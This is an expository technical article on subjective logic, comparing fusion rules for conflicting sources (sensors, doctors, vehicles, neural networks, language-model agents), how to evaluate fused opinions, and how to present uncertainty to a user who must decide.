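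Step 4 is the weakest part of the method. It lowers trust most in the source with less evidence, even though having little evidence is not a sign of being faulty and fusion already gives such a source little weight. The method also has no step that restores trust, so if software ran the revision after every reading, trust in both sources could only fall.

Jøsang and colleagues tested the method on pairs of simulated advisers who gave true recommendations 10, 50 or 90 per cent of the time. They measured the correlation between the error in an adviser's contribution and the amount of revision that adviser received. A high correlation means that the method reduces trust most in the advisers whose contributions are most wrong. The correlation was 0.33 for randomly chosen pairs, 0.77 for a bad adviser paired with a good one, and −0.05 for a good adviser paired with a bad one, so the revisions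 in the last case were slightly counterproductive. The method therefore works well for reducing trust in a bad source that a good one contradicts, but it does not protect the good source.

### When the lone source is right

Suppose the sound sensor, with its opinion of (0.70, 0.10, 0.20), is right that the bearing is worn. A second sensor has slipped on its mounting and recorded 100 readings for wear and 900 against, so its u is 0.002. If both start with full trust, the degree of conflict is 0.558, and 99 per cent of the trust revision falls on the sound sensor. Trust in the correct sensor drops to 0.447, while trust in the slipped one stays above 0.99.

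Some initial doubt about both sensors reduces this effect. If each starts with trust t = 0.85, the slipped sensor's discounted uncertainty rises to 0.15, and the sound sensor's share of the blame falls to about two-thirds, which is still more than the slipped sensor's share.

Adding more sources can make the problem worse. If two of three sensors have failed in the same way, the correct one conflicts with both others, while each failed sensor conflicts with only one. Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014* describes such a case. Two of the aircraft's sensors for angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, were stuck and wrongly reported 4.5 degrees. The limit at the aircraft's speed was 4.2 degrees, so a protection system lowered the nose. The flight computer disregarded the third sensor, which was working correctly, because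 it was programmed to treat two similar values as correct.

The computer used a simple voting rule, not subjective logic. But any method that gives a source less weight for disagreeing with the majority runs the same risk, and some recent machine learning methods do this. *Multi-view* learning combines several kinds of data about one object, such as a photograph and a description. *Robust Fuzzy Multi-view Learning under View Conflict* (2026) gives more weight to views with low uncertainty and little conflict with the others. This helps when errors are independent, because faulty views are then unlikely to agree, but it fails when views share an error, which is common among AI models.

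Jøsang and colleagues mention that trust can also be revised when the user learns the truth about the proposition, which is much safer. Once mechanics have opened the bearing, the engineer knows which sensor was right and can add the result to that sensor's record. Until then, the engineer has good reason to inspect sensors that conflict, but little basis for deciding which one to believe.

### Zadeh's example

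The most famous objection to Dempster's rule also concerns conflict. Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, published it in 1984 in a review of Shafer's book. Two doctors examine the same patient:

| Diagnosis | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 | Dempster's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meningitis | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| Concussion | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Brain tumour | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |

Both doctors consider a tumour very unlikely, yet the rule makes it certain. *Resolving Zadehs Paradox* (2025) sets out the arithmetic. The products for contradictory diagnoses add up to K = 0.9801 + 0.0099 + 0.0099 = 0.9999. The doctors agree only on the tumour, whose product is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Dividing this by 1 − K, which is also 0.0001, gives 1.

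The result makes sense if neither doctor can be wrong. The first has ruled out concussion completely and the second has ruled out meningitis, so a tumour is the only possibility left. Bayes' rule gives the same answer when the findings are independent and the priors are equal, because it multiplies the doctors' probabilities together. The mistake is to treat a diagnosis as impossible because a fallible doctor gave it a probability of zero.

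Trust discounting removes most of the problem. If each doctor is reliable with probability 0.99, the discounted opinions fuse under Dempster's rule to about 0.49 for meningitis, 0.49 for concussion and 0.015 for a tumour, which was a certainty without discounting. Because one per cent of doubt about each doctor changes the result this much, the rule is hard to use safely with real sources, whose reliability nobody knows to within one per cent.

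Jøsang keeps Dempster's rule in subjective logic as "belief constraint fusion" and restricts it to problems where the inputs are constraints. In one of his examples, two friends choosing a film have the same numbers as the doctors. Each rejects the other's favourite and both find a third film barely acceptable, so the third film is the right choice. In another example, two neighbouring base stations detect a mobile phone, which must therefore be in the area where their ranges overlap. When constraints conflict totally, the rule gives no result, which is appropriate for friends who cannot agree on any film.

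This restriction deals with Zadeh's example but is slightly too strict. As the earlier case of two independent symptoms showed, Dempster's rule can also be a fair approximation for fallible sources if they report realistic uncertainty.

### Keeping the disagreement visible

Averaging fusion gives meningitis and concussion 0.495 each and leaves the tumour at 0.01. These probabilities are reasonable, but the uncertainty u is still zero, and the fused opinion looks the same as that of a single doctor who considers meningitis and concussion equally likely.

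*EvidentialRAG* (2026) instead moves conflict into uncertainty. It is designed for language models that answer questions from retrieved documents, which may contradict one another. A parameter λ sets how much of the conflict K becomes uncertainty, and the system also reports the average conflict between documents as a separate diagnostic. With λ = 1, the doctors' uncertainty becomes 0.9999. With equal base rates, each diagnosis then has a probability of about one third. This avoids false certainty but discards the doctors' agreement that a tumour was very unlikely.

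The system also fuses documents one pair at a time, and at λ = 1 the order affects the result. For the three factory sensors, the probability of wear is 0.693 if temperature is fused last and 0.713 if sound is.

Consensus and compromise fusion keeps more of what the sources said. It turns disagreement into belief that "one of these" is true, without saying which. Van der Heijden and colleagues extended it from two sources to any number, in three steps:

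1. Consensus: for each outcome, keep the smallest belief that any source assigns to it. What remains of each source's belief is its residual.
2. Compromise: multiply each residual by the other sources' uncertainties, and assign the result to the same outcome. Where confident sources name different outcomes, multiply their residuals together and assign the product to the group of outcomes they name.
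3. Normalization: multiply the sources' uncertainties to get a preliminary u, then scale the compromise beliefs so that everything sums to 1.

For the doctors, the consensus is 0.01 for a tumour. The residuals are 0.99 for meningitis and 0.99 for concussion. After scaling, all the remaining 0.99 goes to "meningitis or concussion". This matches what most people would conclude from the two reports, and it suggests running a test next to distinguish the two diagnoses.

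The bearing suits the rule less well, because "worn or not worn" covers every possibility and so gives no information. The rule therefore counts belief in that group as uncertainty. For the three sensors, the consensus is 0.10 for wear and 0.10 against, and the preliminary uncertainty is 0.048. The compromise step gives 0.180 for wear, 0.028 against and 0.048 for "worn or not worn". Scaling these by 2.94 and adding them to the consensus and preliminary uncertainty gives a final opinion of 0.629 for wear, 0.182 against and 0.189 uncertainty.

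About three-quarters of that final uncertainty comes from disagreement, not from missing evidence. *Reliable Conflictive Multi-View Learning* (2024) defends this kind of result, arguing that uncertainty should not fall just because there are more views, especially when they conflict. That is reasonable if u is the only warning a user gets. But a single number for both disagreement and missing evidence doesn't show the user what to do next, since more readings can fill a gap in the evidence but will not repair a faulty sensor. Reporting u and the degree of conflict separately would be more useful.

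The version for many sources also mishandles vacuous opinions. Adding a disconnected fourth sensor, which has a vacuous opinion, should change nothing, but under the published formulas it lowers u from 0.189 to 0.048 and raises the probability of wear from 0.723 to 0.744. The vacuous opinion reduces the consensus to zero and cancels every product that records disagreement, so the conflict between the other three sensors disappears from the result. Software that uses this rule should remove vacuous opinions first.

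Jøsang now prefers a simpler method that gives the same kind of answer. It applies weighted fusion, then moves belief from single outcomes to groups of outcomes as far as possible without changing the projected probabilities. Fusing the doctors' opinions this way again gives 0.99 for "meningitis or concussion" and 0.01 for a tumour. A vacuous opinion has no effect on the result, which is a stronger reason to prefer this method than its simplicity. A yes-or-no proposition has only two outcomes, so there is no group smaller than the full set to move belief to, and the result is the same as weighted fusion.

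### Choosing a rule

Jøsang proposes choosing a fusion rule by answering questions about the situation before looking at any results. If total conflict should leave no answer, the rule to use is belief constraint fusion. If not, and two identical opinions should count as more evidence than one, the rule is cumulative fusion. Otherwise, the choice depends on whether a source with no evidence should affect the result, as it does under averaging, and on whether the rule should turn conflicting opinions into a compromise.

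This is better than trying several rules and keeping the most plausible output, since any rule will look good on some example. But an engineer may not know the answers, especially where they depend on whether the sensors' errors are independent. The choice has real consequences for the bearing, where the same three opinions give probabilities of wear from 0.673 to 0.777 and values of u from 0.078 to 0.558. Van der Heijden and colleagues calculated all six results:

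| Fusion rule | Fused opinion (b, d, u) | P | Assumption that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | (0.651, 0.209, 0.140) | 0.721 | The sources have separate evidence about the same frequency |
| Cumulative, with u maximized | (0.442, 0, 0.558) | 0.721 | The evidence is separate, but the proposition concerns a single fact |
| Averaging | (0.509, 0.164, 0.327) | 0.673 | The sources share the same evidence, and one that saw nothing should still count |
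| Weighted | (0.562, 0.146, 0.292) | 0.708 | The sources share the same evidence, and confident ones deserve more weight |
| Belief constraint | (0.738, 0.184, 0.078) | 0.777 | No source is ever wrong, and total conflict should leave no answer |
| Consensus and compromise | (0.629, 0.182, 0.189) | 0.723 | Any source may be wrong, and disagreement should stay visible |

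## Testing whether the fused opinion is accurate

Six fusion rules produced six different opinions about the bearing from the same three sensor opinions. Examining the rules' assumptions can narrow the choice, but finding out which probability was closest to the truth requires opening bearings and inspecting them.

Researchers have to test the fused opinion's accuracy before running any test on people. Users can calibrate their trust only if the opinion's stated probability and uncertainty correspond to its errors. If opinions with low uncertainty (u) are no more reliable than the rest, researchers who see no improvement in users' decisions may wrongly blame the display.

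### What to measure

Accuracy is the share of cases in which P falls on the correct side of 0.5. It is easy to measure but uses little of the information in an opinion. For the three factory sensors, a plain average of the projected probabilities gives 0.60, and cumulative fusion gives 0.72. Bayes' rule gives 0.80 if the sensors are treated as three independent symptoms and the starting odds are even. All three methods predict wear, so their accuracy is the same.

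A scoring rule also takes account of the probability itself. The Brier score is the squared difference between P and the outcome (1 for a worn bearing, 0 for a sound one), averaged over all cases. Lower is better, and answering 0.5 every time scores 0.25. If a fraction p of the bearings with these readings are worn, the expected score is:

p(1 − p) + (P − p)²

The term p(1 − p) is the same for every method, while (P − p)² is the penalty for getting the frequency wrong. If p were 0.72, cumulative fusion would score 0.202, Bayes' rule 0.208 and the plain average 0.216.

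If P is well calibrated, about 70 per cent of bearings with a P of about 0.7 will turn out to be worn. Checking this takes a lot of data. For the same readings, cumulative fusion gives a P of 0.721 and averaging fusion gives 0.673. To choose between them, mechanics would have to open about 365 bearings with those readings just to make the gap twice the sampling error.

Accuracy, the Brier score and calibration all concern P, so a system can do well on them with a useless u. Suppose mechanics open 200 bearings for each of two systems, which happen to give the same spread of outputs:

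| P | u | Bearings | Worn, system X | Worn, system Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.10 | 50 | 40 | 47 |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 50 | 40 | 33 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 50 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 50 | 10 | 17 |

Both systems are right 80 per cent of the time and have a Brier score of 0.16. Both are also calibrated, since 80 per cent of the bearings with P = 0.80 are worn, as are 20 per cent of those with P = 0.20. But system X is wrong in 20 per cent of cases whether u is low or high, while system Y is wrong in 6 per cent of cases when u is low and 34 per cent when u is high.

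The AUROC is a common summary of this difference. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen error has a higher u than a randomly chosen correct output, with ties counting as half. It is 0.50 for system X, which is no better than guessing, and 0.72 for system Y.

However, System Y's u is informative partly because its P could be better. Anyone who knew these figures would replace the P of 0.80 with 0.94 when u is low and 0.66 when u is high, and u would then add nothing about whether a particular bearing is worn. In an ideal system, u shows how far P may be from the long-run frequency, and so how much new evidence might move P. At P = 0.80 and W = 2, the Beta curve has a standard deviation of 0.09 when u is 0.10 and 0.16 when u is 0.40, and errors in the estimated frequency should be about that size. Checking this requires knowing the true frequency, which is always possible in a simulation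 but rarely possible with real bearings.

### Simulated agents that report on one another

Cerutti, Kaplan and colleagues (2015), in *Subjective Logic Operators in Trust Assessment*, compared Jøsang's rules with geometric alternatives in networks of 50 simulated agents. Kaplan is the same critic who objected to anecdotal justifications of belief theories. The simulation worked as follows:

1. Each agent received a random probability of answering truthfully, known only to the experimenters.
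2. Agents that could communicate asked each other a question with a known answer between 2 and 29 times. They counted the true and false answers and converted the counts into opinions with W = 2.
3. One agent, the explorer, asked its contacts for their opinions about agents it had never met. Each contact either passed on its real opinion or, when it lied, sent a random one.
4. The explorer discounted each report by its trust in the contact and fused the results. The experimenters compared the fused opinion with the true probability.

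They ran 1,250 such explorations. Jøsang's side of the comparison used discounting by belief in the source, followed by cumulative fusion. The alternatives were four other discounting rules, all followed by a fusion rule that averages the opinions directly:

b = Σᵢ Kᵢbᵢ / Σᵢ Kᵢ

The formulas for d and u have the same form, and Kᵢ is the projected probability that source i is trustworthy. With the base rate fixed at 0.5, the formulas also average the projected probabilities. Three equally trusted factory sensors would give (0.40, 0.20, 0.40) and P = 0.60, which is the plain average. For P, the experiment in effect compares cumulative fusion with a trust-weighted average of probabilities, although the paper presents its approach as geometry.

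The discounting rules also differ. Suppose the trust opinion about a source is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and the source reports complete belief. Jøsang's rule returns (0.8, 0, 0.2), while all four alternatives return the trust opinion itself, which has less uncertainty.

Cerutti and colleagues measured two distances from the truth. One is the error in P. The other is the straight-line distance between the fused opinion and an "ideal" opinion with the true probability and u = 0. The medians were:

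| Alternative discounting rule | Error in P: alternative | Error in P: Jøsang | Distance from ideal: alternative | Distance from ideal: Jøsang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, widest range | 0.141 | 0.144 | 0.415 | 0.585 |
| Naive | 0.156 | 0.155 | 0.454 | 0.608 |
| Geometric, middle range | 0.143 | 0.142 | 0.457 | 0.584 |
| Geometric, narrowest range (raises uncertainty most) | 0.163 | 0.145 | 0.607 | 0.593 |

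Jøsang's figures vary because each row comes from a separate set of explorations. The best alternative lowered the median error in P by 0.003, or about 2 per cent. Since the agents' true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, answering 0.5 for every agent would have given a median error of 0.25. Using the reports therefore reduced the error much more than choosing between the best rules did.

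The paper describes the best alternative as 5 per cent closer to the truth on the error in P and 56 per cent closer on the distance from the ideal. These figures come from a rank-based statistical test and are not reductions in error. The differences are highly statistically significant, but almost any difference would be with roughly 400,000 paired comparisons.

The larger gap, 0.415 against 0.585, is also weak evidence, because the ideal opinion has no uncertainty and so the measure penalises even justified uncertainty. Suppose an agent's true probability is 0.8. Ten observations, eight of them truthful, give (0.667, 0.167, 0.167), with a P of 0.75 and a distance from the ideal of 0.216. The dogmatic opinion (0.7, 0.3, 0) has a less accurate P and implies infinite evidence, yet its distance is only 0.141. The gap shows that the alternative rule left less uncertainty, but establishing that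 this was justified would require checking whether errors were smaller where u was lower.

### Simulated human judges

In *Simulating human decision making for testing soft and hard/soft fusion algorithms*, Bucci, Acharya and Kam (2013) simulated people instead of trust networks. They used a psychological model in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it favours one answer strongly enough, then keeps gathering briefly before stating a level of confidence. They fused the simulated judgments with five rules, including Bayes' rule, Dempster's rule and the "consensus operator", an older name for cumulative fusion.

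Bayes' rule and Dempster's rule did as well as the consensus operator, and sometimes better. This fits the earlier example of two symptoms, because several judges answering one factual question also provide separate indications of a single fact. But some of these comparisons also used a measure of each source's reliability, so the formula may not fully explain the result.

A follow-up, *Subjective confidence and source reliability in soft data fusion* (2014), raises doubts about the value of stated confidence. Bucci, Acharya and colleagues simulated people judging which of two cities is larger and compared fusion rules that use different information. With more than five sources, the rules that used only decisions and stated confidence did worst. Rules that also used each source's track record did better, but only about as well as rules that use only decisions, such as majority voting.

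The study did not test subjective logic's fusion rule, but it is relevant to any system that converts "fairly sure" into an uncertainty value, u. If 11 judges make independent errors and each is right 70 per cent of the time, the majority is right 92 per cent of the time, which leaves little room for confidence ratings to improve accuracy.

Simulations like these can show that a rule fails even under favourable conditions and can isolate the effect of one factor, such as the number of sources. But the experimenters decide how the errors arise. In the trust networks, a lying agent sent a random opinion, whereas a sensor on a loose bracket tends to err in the same direction every time. If simulated sources make independent errors, rules that assume independence will score well, but those scores will not hold for sources like the nine language models, which were equivalent to only about two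 independent ones.

### False messages between vehicles

Vehicle networks offer a more realistic test. Cars broadcast their positions to each other, and a cryptographic signature can prove who sent a message but not that the stated position is true. In *Enhanced Position Verification for VANETs using Subjective Logic*, Van der Heijden, Al-Momani and colleagues (2017) fused two detectors of false positions and tested them in simulated traffic based on real data from Luxembourg.

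The range detector checks whether the claimed position lies within radio range. Its uncertainty is 1 at the limit of the range, which the researchers set at 400 metres, and falls on either side:

u = exp(−(δ − θ)² / 2σ²)

Here δ is the claimed distance, θ is the limit and σ sets how quickly the uncertainty falls. The remaining 1 − u becomes belief that the message is honest if the claimed distance is within range, and disbelief otherwise. The neighbour detector checks whether nearby cars list the sender among their own neighbours, and this detector's uncertainty falls as the number of neighbours grows.

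Cumulative fusion of the two detectors "slightly outperforms" the original fixed-threshold range detector, with fewer false alarms and fewer missed attacks. The researchers explain that the neighbour detector affects only messages that leave the range detector very uncertain. Performance barely changed with traffic density or the share of attackers, but the fused detector often missed attackers who shifted their position only slightly.

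The range detector's formula probably contributes to those misses. A claim inside the range is possible, but that is weak evidence that it is true. With σ at 100 metres, for instance, the formula gives a claimed distance of 100 metres a belief of 0.989 and an uncertainty of 0.011, equivalent to 178 supporting observations. If ten neighbours all contradict the claim with a combined uncertainty of 0.37, they add the equivalent of only 3.4 observations against it, and the fused belief is still 0.97. The neighbours' evidence would have had more effect on the fused belief if the range detector's opinion had been less certain.

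Van der Heijden and colleagues compared fusion with the separate detectors, but not with averaging or Bayes' rule. A simple rule that consults the neighbours only when a claim is close to the range limit might have achieved much the same improvement. The researchers also reported only detection and false-alarm rates, which don't show whether P was calibrated or whether u tracked the errors.

Later work has moved from single detectors to general frameworks. Hermann, Trkulja and colleagues (2024) used subjective logic to let a vehicle component assess whether it can trust the data it receives. In *Vehicle-to-Everything Trust*, Trkulja, Hermann and colleagues (2025) applied the framework to cooperative cruise control. In *Hyperparameter Optimization-Based Trust Quantification for Misbehavior Detection Systems*, Hermann, Trkulja and colleagues (2025) tuned the step that went wrong in the example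 above, the conversion of detector outputs into trust values. Testing the result then requires attacks that were not used in the tuning.

The best evidence that uncommitted belief helps vehicles make decisions comes from a method related to subjective logic. In Abasıkeleş-Turgut (2026), *From Trust Scores to Driver Decisions*, simulated vehicles judge whether a reported hazard is real. They fuse reports with Yager's rule, a variant of Dempster's rule that treats conflict as uncertainty, and wait for more reports if neither answer is far enough ahead. They made the wrong decision 5.1% of the time, compared with 16.2% and 10.6% for two published systems. One takes a trust-weighted vote, and the other averages probabilities and moves the average towards 0.5 when reports are mixed.

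Abasıkeleş-Turgut registered the test plan in advance, tuned every system by the same procedure and included fourteen kinds of attack. In every condition, the system missed fewer hazards and caused fewer unnecessary detours than a rule that always had to answer yes or no. The comparison with the published systems doesn't show the effect of the fusion rule alone, because the systems also calculate trust differently. Yager's rule did worst in every simulation that Bucci and colleagues ran in 2013, so the system's success may be due more to the option to wait than to Yager's rule.

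### Opinions inside a neural network

*PaTAS* attaches an opinion to every input, parameter and output of a neural network. It calculates the opinion on a neuron's output by discounting each input's opinion by the trust in the corresponding parameter, then applying averaging fusion. Trust in a parameter comes from training, during which small corrections count as evidence for trusting it and large ones as evidence against.

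The proposition is always that a quantity rests on reliable evidence. The developers state that the resulting trust is not the probability that the prediction is correct. But a user who must act on the prediction needs to know how likely it is to be correct, so it is fair to ask how well the trust tracks errors.

The developers compared PaTAS with the network's ordinary softmax confidence and with an "input check", which measures how closely each pixel matches its usual values in the training data. These are AUROC scores, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

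| Task | PaTAS | Input check alone | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling correct from incorrect predictions, clean digits | 0.979 | not reported | 0.979 |
| The same with corrupted digits | 0.895 | not reported | 0.974 |
| Detecting corrupted digits | 0.972 | 1.000 | 0.631 |
| Detecting clothing, network trained on digits | 0.975 | 1.000 | 0.883 |
| Detecting digits, network trained on clothing | 0.781 | 0.481 | 0.805 |
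| Detecting corrupted colour photographs | 0.732 | 0.723 | 0.700 |

PaTAS is much better than softmax at detecting most unusual inputs, but it is no better at predicting errors on clean digits and clearly worse on corrupted ones. The network usually classified corrupted digits correctly, so lowering trust in them made PaTAS worse at predicting errors. The developers acknowledge that most of the detection comes from the input check. When they replaced it with complete trust in every input, the score for detecting corrupted digits fell from 0.972 to 0.639.

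The input check does use subjective logic's evidence counts, but they make no difference to its ranking. Each pixel has a weight w and a match g between 0 and 1, and contributes this evidence:

r = 50·w·g

s = 50·w·(1 − g)

The two always add up to 50·w, so every image has the same total evidence and the same u, which is at most about 0.0001 for the digit images. P therefore depends only on the weighted average of g, and a plain weighted average would rank the images in the same order as P. The input check's u is an extreme case of system X above, since it can't be used to distinguish between images.

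Propagating trust through the network is more useful when the training data are bad. The developers altered a third of the training images by adding a small patch and swapping the labels of 6s and 9s. The network still classified clean 3s and clean 6s correctly about 98 per cent of the time, but trust was 0.884 for the 3s and only 0.503 for the 6s. Softmax confidence does not reveal such problems in the training data. But trust was also 0.503 for patched 6s, which the network got right only 1 per cent of the time, so a user who saw only the trust figure could not distinguish them from clean 6s. The input check did separate patched from clean images perfectly.

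In another test, randomly changing 10 per cent of the training labels lowered trust from 0.998 to 0.682, while accuracy fell only from 97.9 to 94.7 per cent. Changing 50 per cent of the labels lowered accuracy to 82.8 per cent, but trust was almost the same, at 0.681. PaTAS therefore detected corrupted labels here but didn't measure how much damage they had done. A much simpler check, counting the training labels that contradict the network's confident predictions, estimated the share of changed labels as 9.9 and 46.1 per cent in the two cases. However, this check requires someone to keep the training data, which PaTAS doesn't need for the audit.

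### Labels, classifiers and language models

Vasilakes and colleagues compared their subjective logic encoding of labels from several annotators with plain averaging, and the encoding did better in the simulations described earlier. When they removed unreliable annotators first, every method improved, but averaging and majority voting gained more than subjective logic did. Much of the original advantage therefore seems to come from taking annotators' reliability into account, which plain averaging did not do. Across their simulated and real data, they describe the method as more flexible than existing ones while matching their performance.

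Majority voting is a standard baseline for language-model agents that answer the same question. It can fail when agents share training or influence each other, because they may agree on the same wrong answer and support it with similar reasoning. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) calls this "confabulation consensus". Its method removes duplicate reasoning and examines the points where agents diverge, instead of counting votes. Cumulative fusion would not solve this problem by itself, because it also assumes independent evidence.

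*Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes a comparison of three voting schemes for language models. Weighting votes by stated confidence did slightly better than plain majority voting, but only after a correction for the models' general overconfidence. A designer who turns an agent's stated confidence directly into 1 − u would skip that correction. A fair test of subjective logic for such agents would give subjective logic, a weighted vote, a plain average and Bayes' rule the same answers and corrected confidence, and score them all on questions not used for the correction.

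## Showing the fused opinion to a user who must decide

A user in the factory can either stop the production line or keep it running. Suppose that stopping for a sound bearing costs 7 units of money, running on with a worn one costs 3, and the right decision costs nothing. If P is the probability of wear, stopping has an expected cost of 7(1 − P) and running has an expected cost of 3P. Stopping is cheaper when:

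P > 7 / (7 + 3) = 0.7

Cumulative fusion of the three sensors gives 0.721, so the user should stop, but averaging fusion gives 0.673, so the user should run on. A user who sees only a recommendation can't tell that it depended on an engineer's earlier choice of fusion rule. The base rate can also change the recommendation. If it were 0.05 instead of 0.5, cumulative fusion would give 0.658, and the user should run on.

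A wrong choice does little harm when P is close to 0.7. The expected loss from running on exceeds that from stopping by 10P − 7, which is only 0.21 units at P = 0.721, where either choice has an expected loss of about 2. But if the sensors really report three independent symptoms, Bayes' rule gives P = 0.80, and a user who runs on because averaging gave 0.673 has an expected loss one unit higher than if they had stopped.

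### What u adds to the decision

When a user makes a single choice by expected cost, two opinions with the same P lead to the same decision, however much their evidence and u differ. The Beta curve spreads belief over many possible frequencies of wear, but the expected cost of running is 3 times the curve's mean, which is P.

Jøsang (2016), in *Decision Making Under Vagueness and Uncertainty*, accepts this and uses the amount of evidence only to break ties. In one example, urn X holds 70 red balls, 10 black ones and 20 that could be either color, and drawing black pays $1,000. Urn Y holds 40 red, 20 black and 40 that could be either, and drawing black pays $500. With a base rate of 0.5, the probability of black is 0.2 for X and 0.4 for Y, so both bets have an expected value of $200. Jøsang chooses Y because its belief mass for black is higher, at 0.2 against 0.1 for X.

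That reason is weak because the expected payout lies between $100 and $300 for either urn, depending on the unknown balls, so the missing evidence matters equally in both. Someone might still prefer Y, which pays less but more often, out of ordinary risk aversion.

The uncertainty u becomes useful when the user can wait for more evidence. Take the two earlier opinions that both have P = 0.5, with W = 2 and a base rate of 0.5:

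| Opinion | P now | P after two more readings for wear | Readings for wear in a row needed to pass 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.05, 0.05, 0.90) | 0.50 | 0.74 | 2 |
| (0.45, 0.45, 0.10) | 0.50 | 0.55 | 14 |

Two more readings can change the decision only under the first opinion, so they are worth nothing under the second. Under the first, the Beta curve implies a 0.33 chance that both readings will favour wear. If they do, stopping will cost 0.37 units less than running, so the two readings are worth about 0.33 × 0.37 = 0.12 units on average. Waiting is worthwhile if the delay costs less than that.

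Unlike further readings of the same kind, a mechanic's inspection is worth the same under either opinion. Whether u is 0.90 or 0.10, the user's best choice now is to run on, at an expected cost of 1.5. An inspection that establishes whether the bearing is worn removes that cost, so it is worth 1.5 units in both cases. Low u is a reason not to wait for more of the same readings, but a better test can still be worthwhile.

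The table also assumes that the readings estimate a frequency. If each reading were instead an independent report on this one bearing, right 80 per cent of the time, equal evidence for and against wear would cancel out. One more reading for wear would then raise P from 0.5 to 0.8 in both cases.

*URREF Self-Confidence in Information Fusion Trust* (Blasch, Jøsang and colleagues) describes a procedure for this second situation, devised by the statistician Abraham Wald. For each reading, the user takes the logarithm of how many times more probable the reading is if the bearing is worn than if it is sound. The user keeps watching and adding up these values until the total crosses an upper or lower limit, then decides. The total measures how strongly the evidence favours one answer and is calculated without u.

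### Does missing evidence call for caution?

Ellsberg's urn suggests that many people want to treat a poorly evidenced probability more cautiously than a well-evidenced one. One way is to choose the action with the lowest worst-case expected cost over all probabilities from b to b + u. For the three sensors under cumulative fusion, that range is 0.651 to 0.791. The worst-case expected cost is 7 × 0.349 = 2.44 for stopping and 3 × 0.791 = 2.37 for running. A cautious user therefore chooses to keep running, even though P is above 0.7, the threshold above which stopping has the lower expected cost.

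The cautious choice here is to keep running, because a needless stop is the worse mistake. Stopping would be the cautious choice if a missed stop were worse. A general warning to "take care, uncertainty is high" therefore doesn't help a user who doesn't know which mistake is worse.

The best argument for this kind of caution is that P depends on a base rate, which may be a guess. P ranges from b to b + u as the base rate goes from 0 to 1, so a cautious user who considers the whole range doesn't have to trust any particular base rate.

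Baron (2017), in *Uncertainty and Probability within Utilitarian Theory*, replies that the distinction between ambiguity and ordinary risk is a matter of perception, and that a theory of good decisions doesn't need it. Baron relies on the personalist view, which treats a probability as a person's degree of belief. On that view, someone with little evidence still has a degree of belief and should act on it.

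Baron's position is stronger if the factory has decent maintenance records. If P is calibrated even where u is high, a user who minimises expected cost will pay less over many decisions than one who always prepares for the worst case. The worst-case rule also gives weight to base rates near 0 or 1 that nobody in the factory believes.

When the base rate a is a guess, the user can check whether it affects the decision. For the fused sensors, P = 0.651 + 0.140a, which exceeds 0.7 when a is above 0.35. An engineer who is sure that far fewer than 35 per cent of such bearings are worn can keep the machine running without taking a side in the debate about ambiguity.

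### Ways of showing an opinion

Kulyk, Reinheimer and colleagues (2017), in *Advancing Trust Visualisations for Wider Applicability and User Acceptance*, note that only a few visual displays exist for communicating statements of trust. The table shows how the result of cumulative fusion would look in several formats:

| Format | What the user sees | What the user has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Three numbers | (0.651, 0.209, 0.140) | The base rate, and how to calculate P |
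| Triangle | A point near the bottom edge, towards the belief corner | How to project the point onto the edge |
| Divided bar | A bar of length 0.721, with 0.651 solid and 0.070 shaded | That the shaded part comes from the base rate |
| Beta curve | A hump with its peak at 0.757 | That the mean matters for the decision, not the peak |
| Interval | 0.651 to 0.791 | What kind of interval it is |
| Words | For example, "likely, with high confidence" | Where the designer drew the boundaries |
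| Alert when u is high | Nothing | What triggers the alert |

The three numbers leave out the expected probability, which matters most. In *Belief Calculus*, Jøsang concedes that neither an opinion nor a Beta curve shows it explicitly, and calls this a barrier to quick and intuitive interpretation. A user who compares the belief of 0.651, rather than the expected probability of 0.721, with the threshold of 0.7 will wrongly decide to keep running. Jøsang proposes showing the expected probability P instead, along with the uncertainty u (here 0.140) and the base rate (0.5).

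A user can also easily misread u as the chance of error. They might take u = 0.14 to mean that "worn" has a 14 per cent chance of being wrong, when the chance is 1 − P, or 28 per cent. The gap can be much larger. Jøsang and colleagues point out that an opinion of (0.5, 0.5, 0) has no uncertainty and yet gives no basis for choosing. Either answer has an even chance of being wrong. Conversely, with a base rate of 0.01, the opinion (0, 0.10, 0.90) is almost all uncertainty, but "not worn" has less than a 1 per cent chance of being wrong.

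The triangle is compact, but reading P from it takes some geometry. Most people would probably look straight down from the point to the bottom edge, which is correct only when the base rate is 0.5. With a base rate of 0.05, a user who does this reads 0.721 instead of 0.658, and the threshold lies between the two values.

The divided bar is Jøsang's "mass-sum diagram", simplified for a yes-or-no question. Its total length is P, so a designer can mark the threshold on it. For the bearing, the solid part ends before 0.7 and the shaded part ends after it, so the user can see that the decision depends on the base rate. But the length of the shaded part is the uncertainty u multiplied by the base rate a. With a base rate of 0.05, it shrinks to 0.007, and an opinion with moderate uncertainty looks almost certain.

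A Beta curve shows how widely the plausible frequencies are spread, but a reader is tempted to use only its peak. Cumulative and averaging fusion both produce curves that peak at 0.757, because both keep the same ratio of evidence for and against. The mean is 0.721 under cumulative fusion and 0.673 under averaging fusion. A user who goes by the peak will stop in both cases and never learn that the two rules give different results.

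The range from b to b + u isn't a confidence interval, and with plenty of evidence it is far too narrow to serve as one. With 80 readings for wear and 20 against, it runs from 0.784 to 0.804, a width of 0.02. The standard deviation of the Beta curve is 0.04, so the true frequency could easily lie outside the range. The mismatch grows with more data because u shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of readings, while the standard deviation shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to its square root. If users will treat the interval as a margin of error, one calculated from the Beta curve is a better choice.

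Users can read an opinion expressed in words without doing any arithmetic. *Reasoning Under Uncertainty with Subjective Logic* (Jøsang, 2016) sets out a grid of nine levels of likelihood, from "absolutely not" to "absolutely", and five levels of confidence. The base rate rules out some of the 45 combinations. Tuberculosis is rare, so it would be wrong to call a patient "likely" to be infected while reporting high uncertainty. With a base rate of 0.05 and an uncertainty of 0.90, the projected probability can't exceed 0.145. A program could use this constraint to catch self-contradictory opinions.

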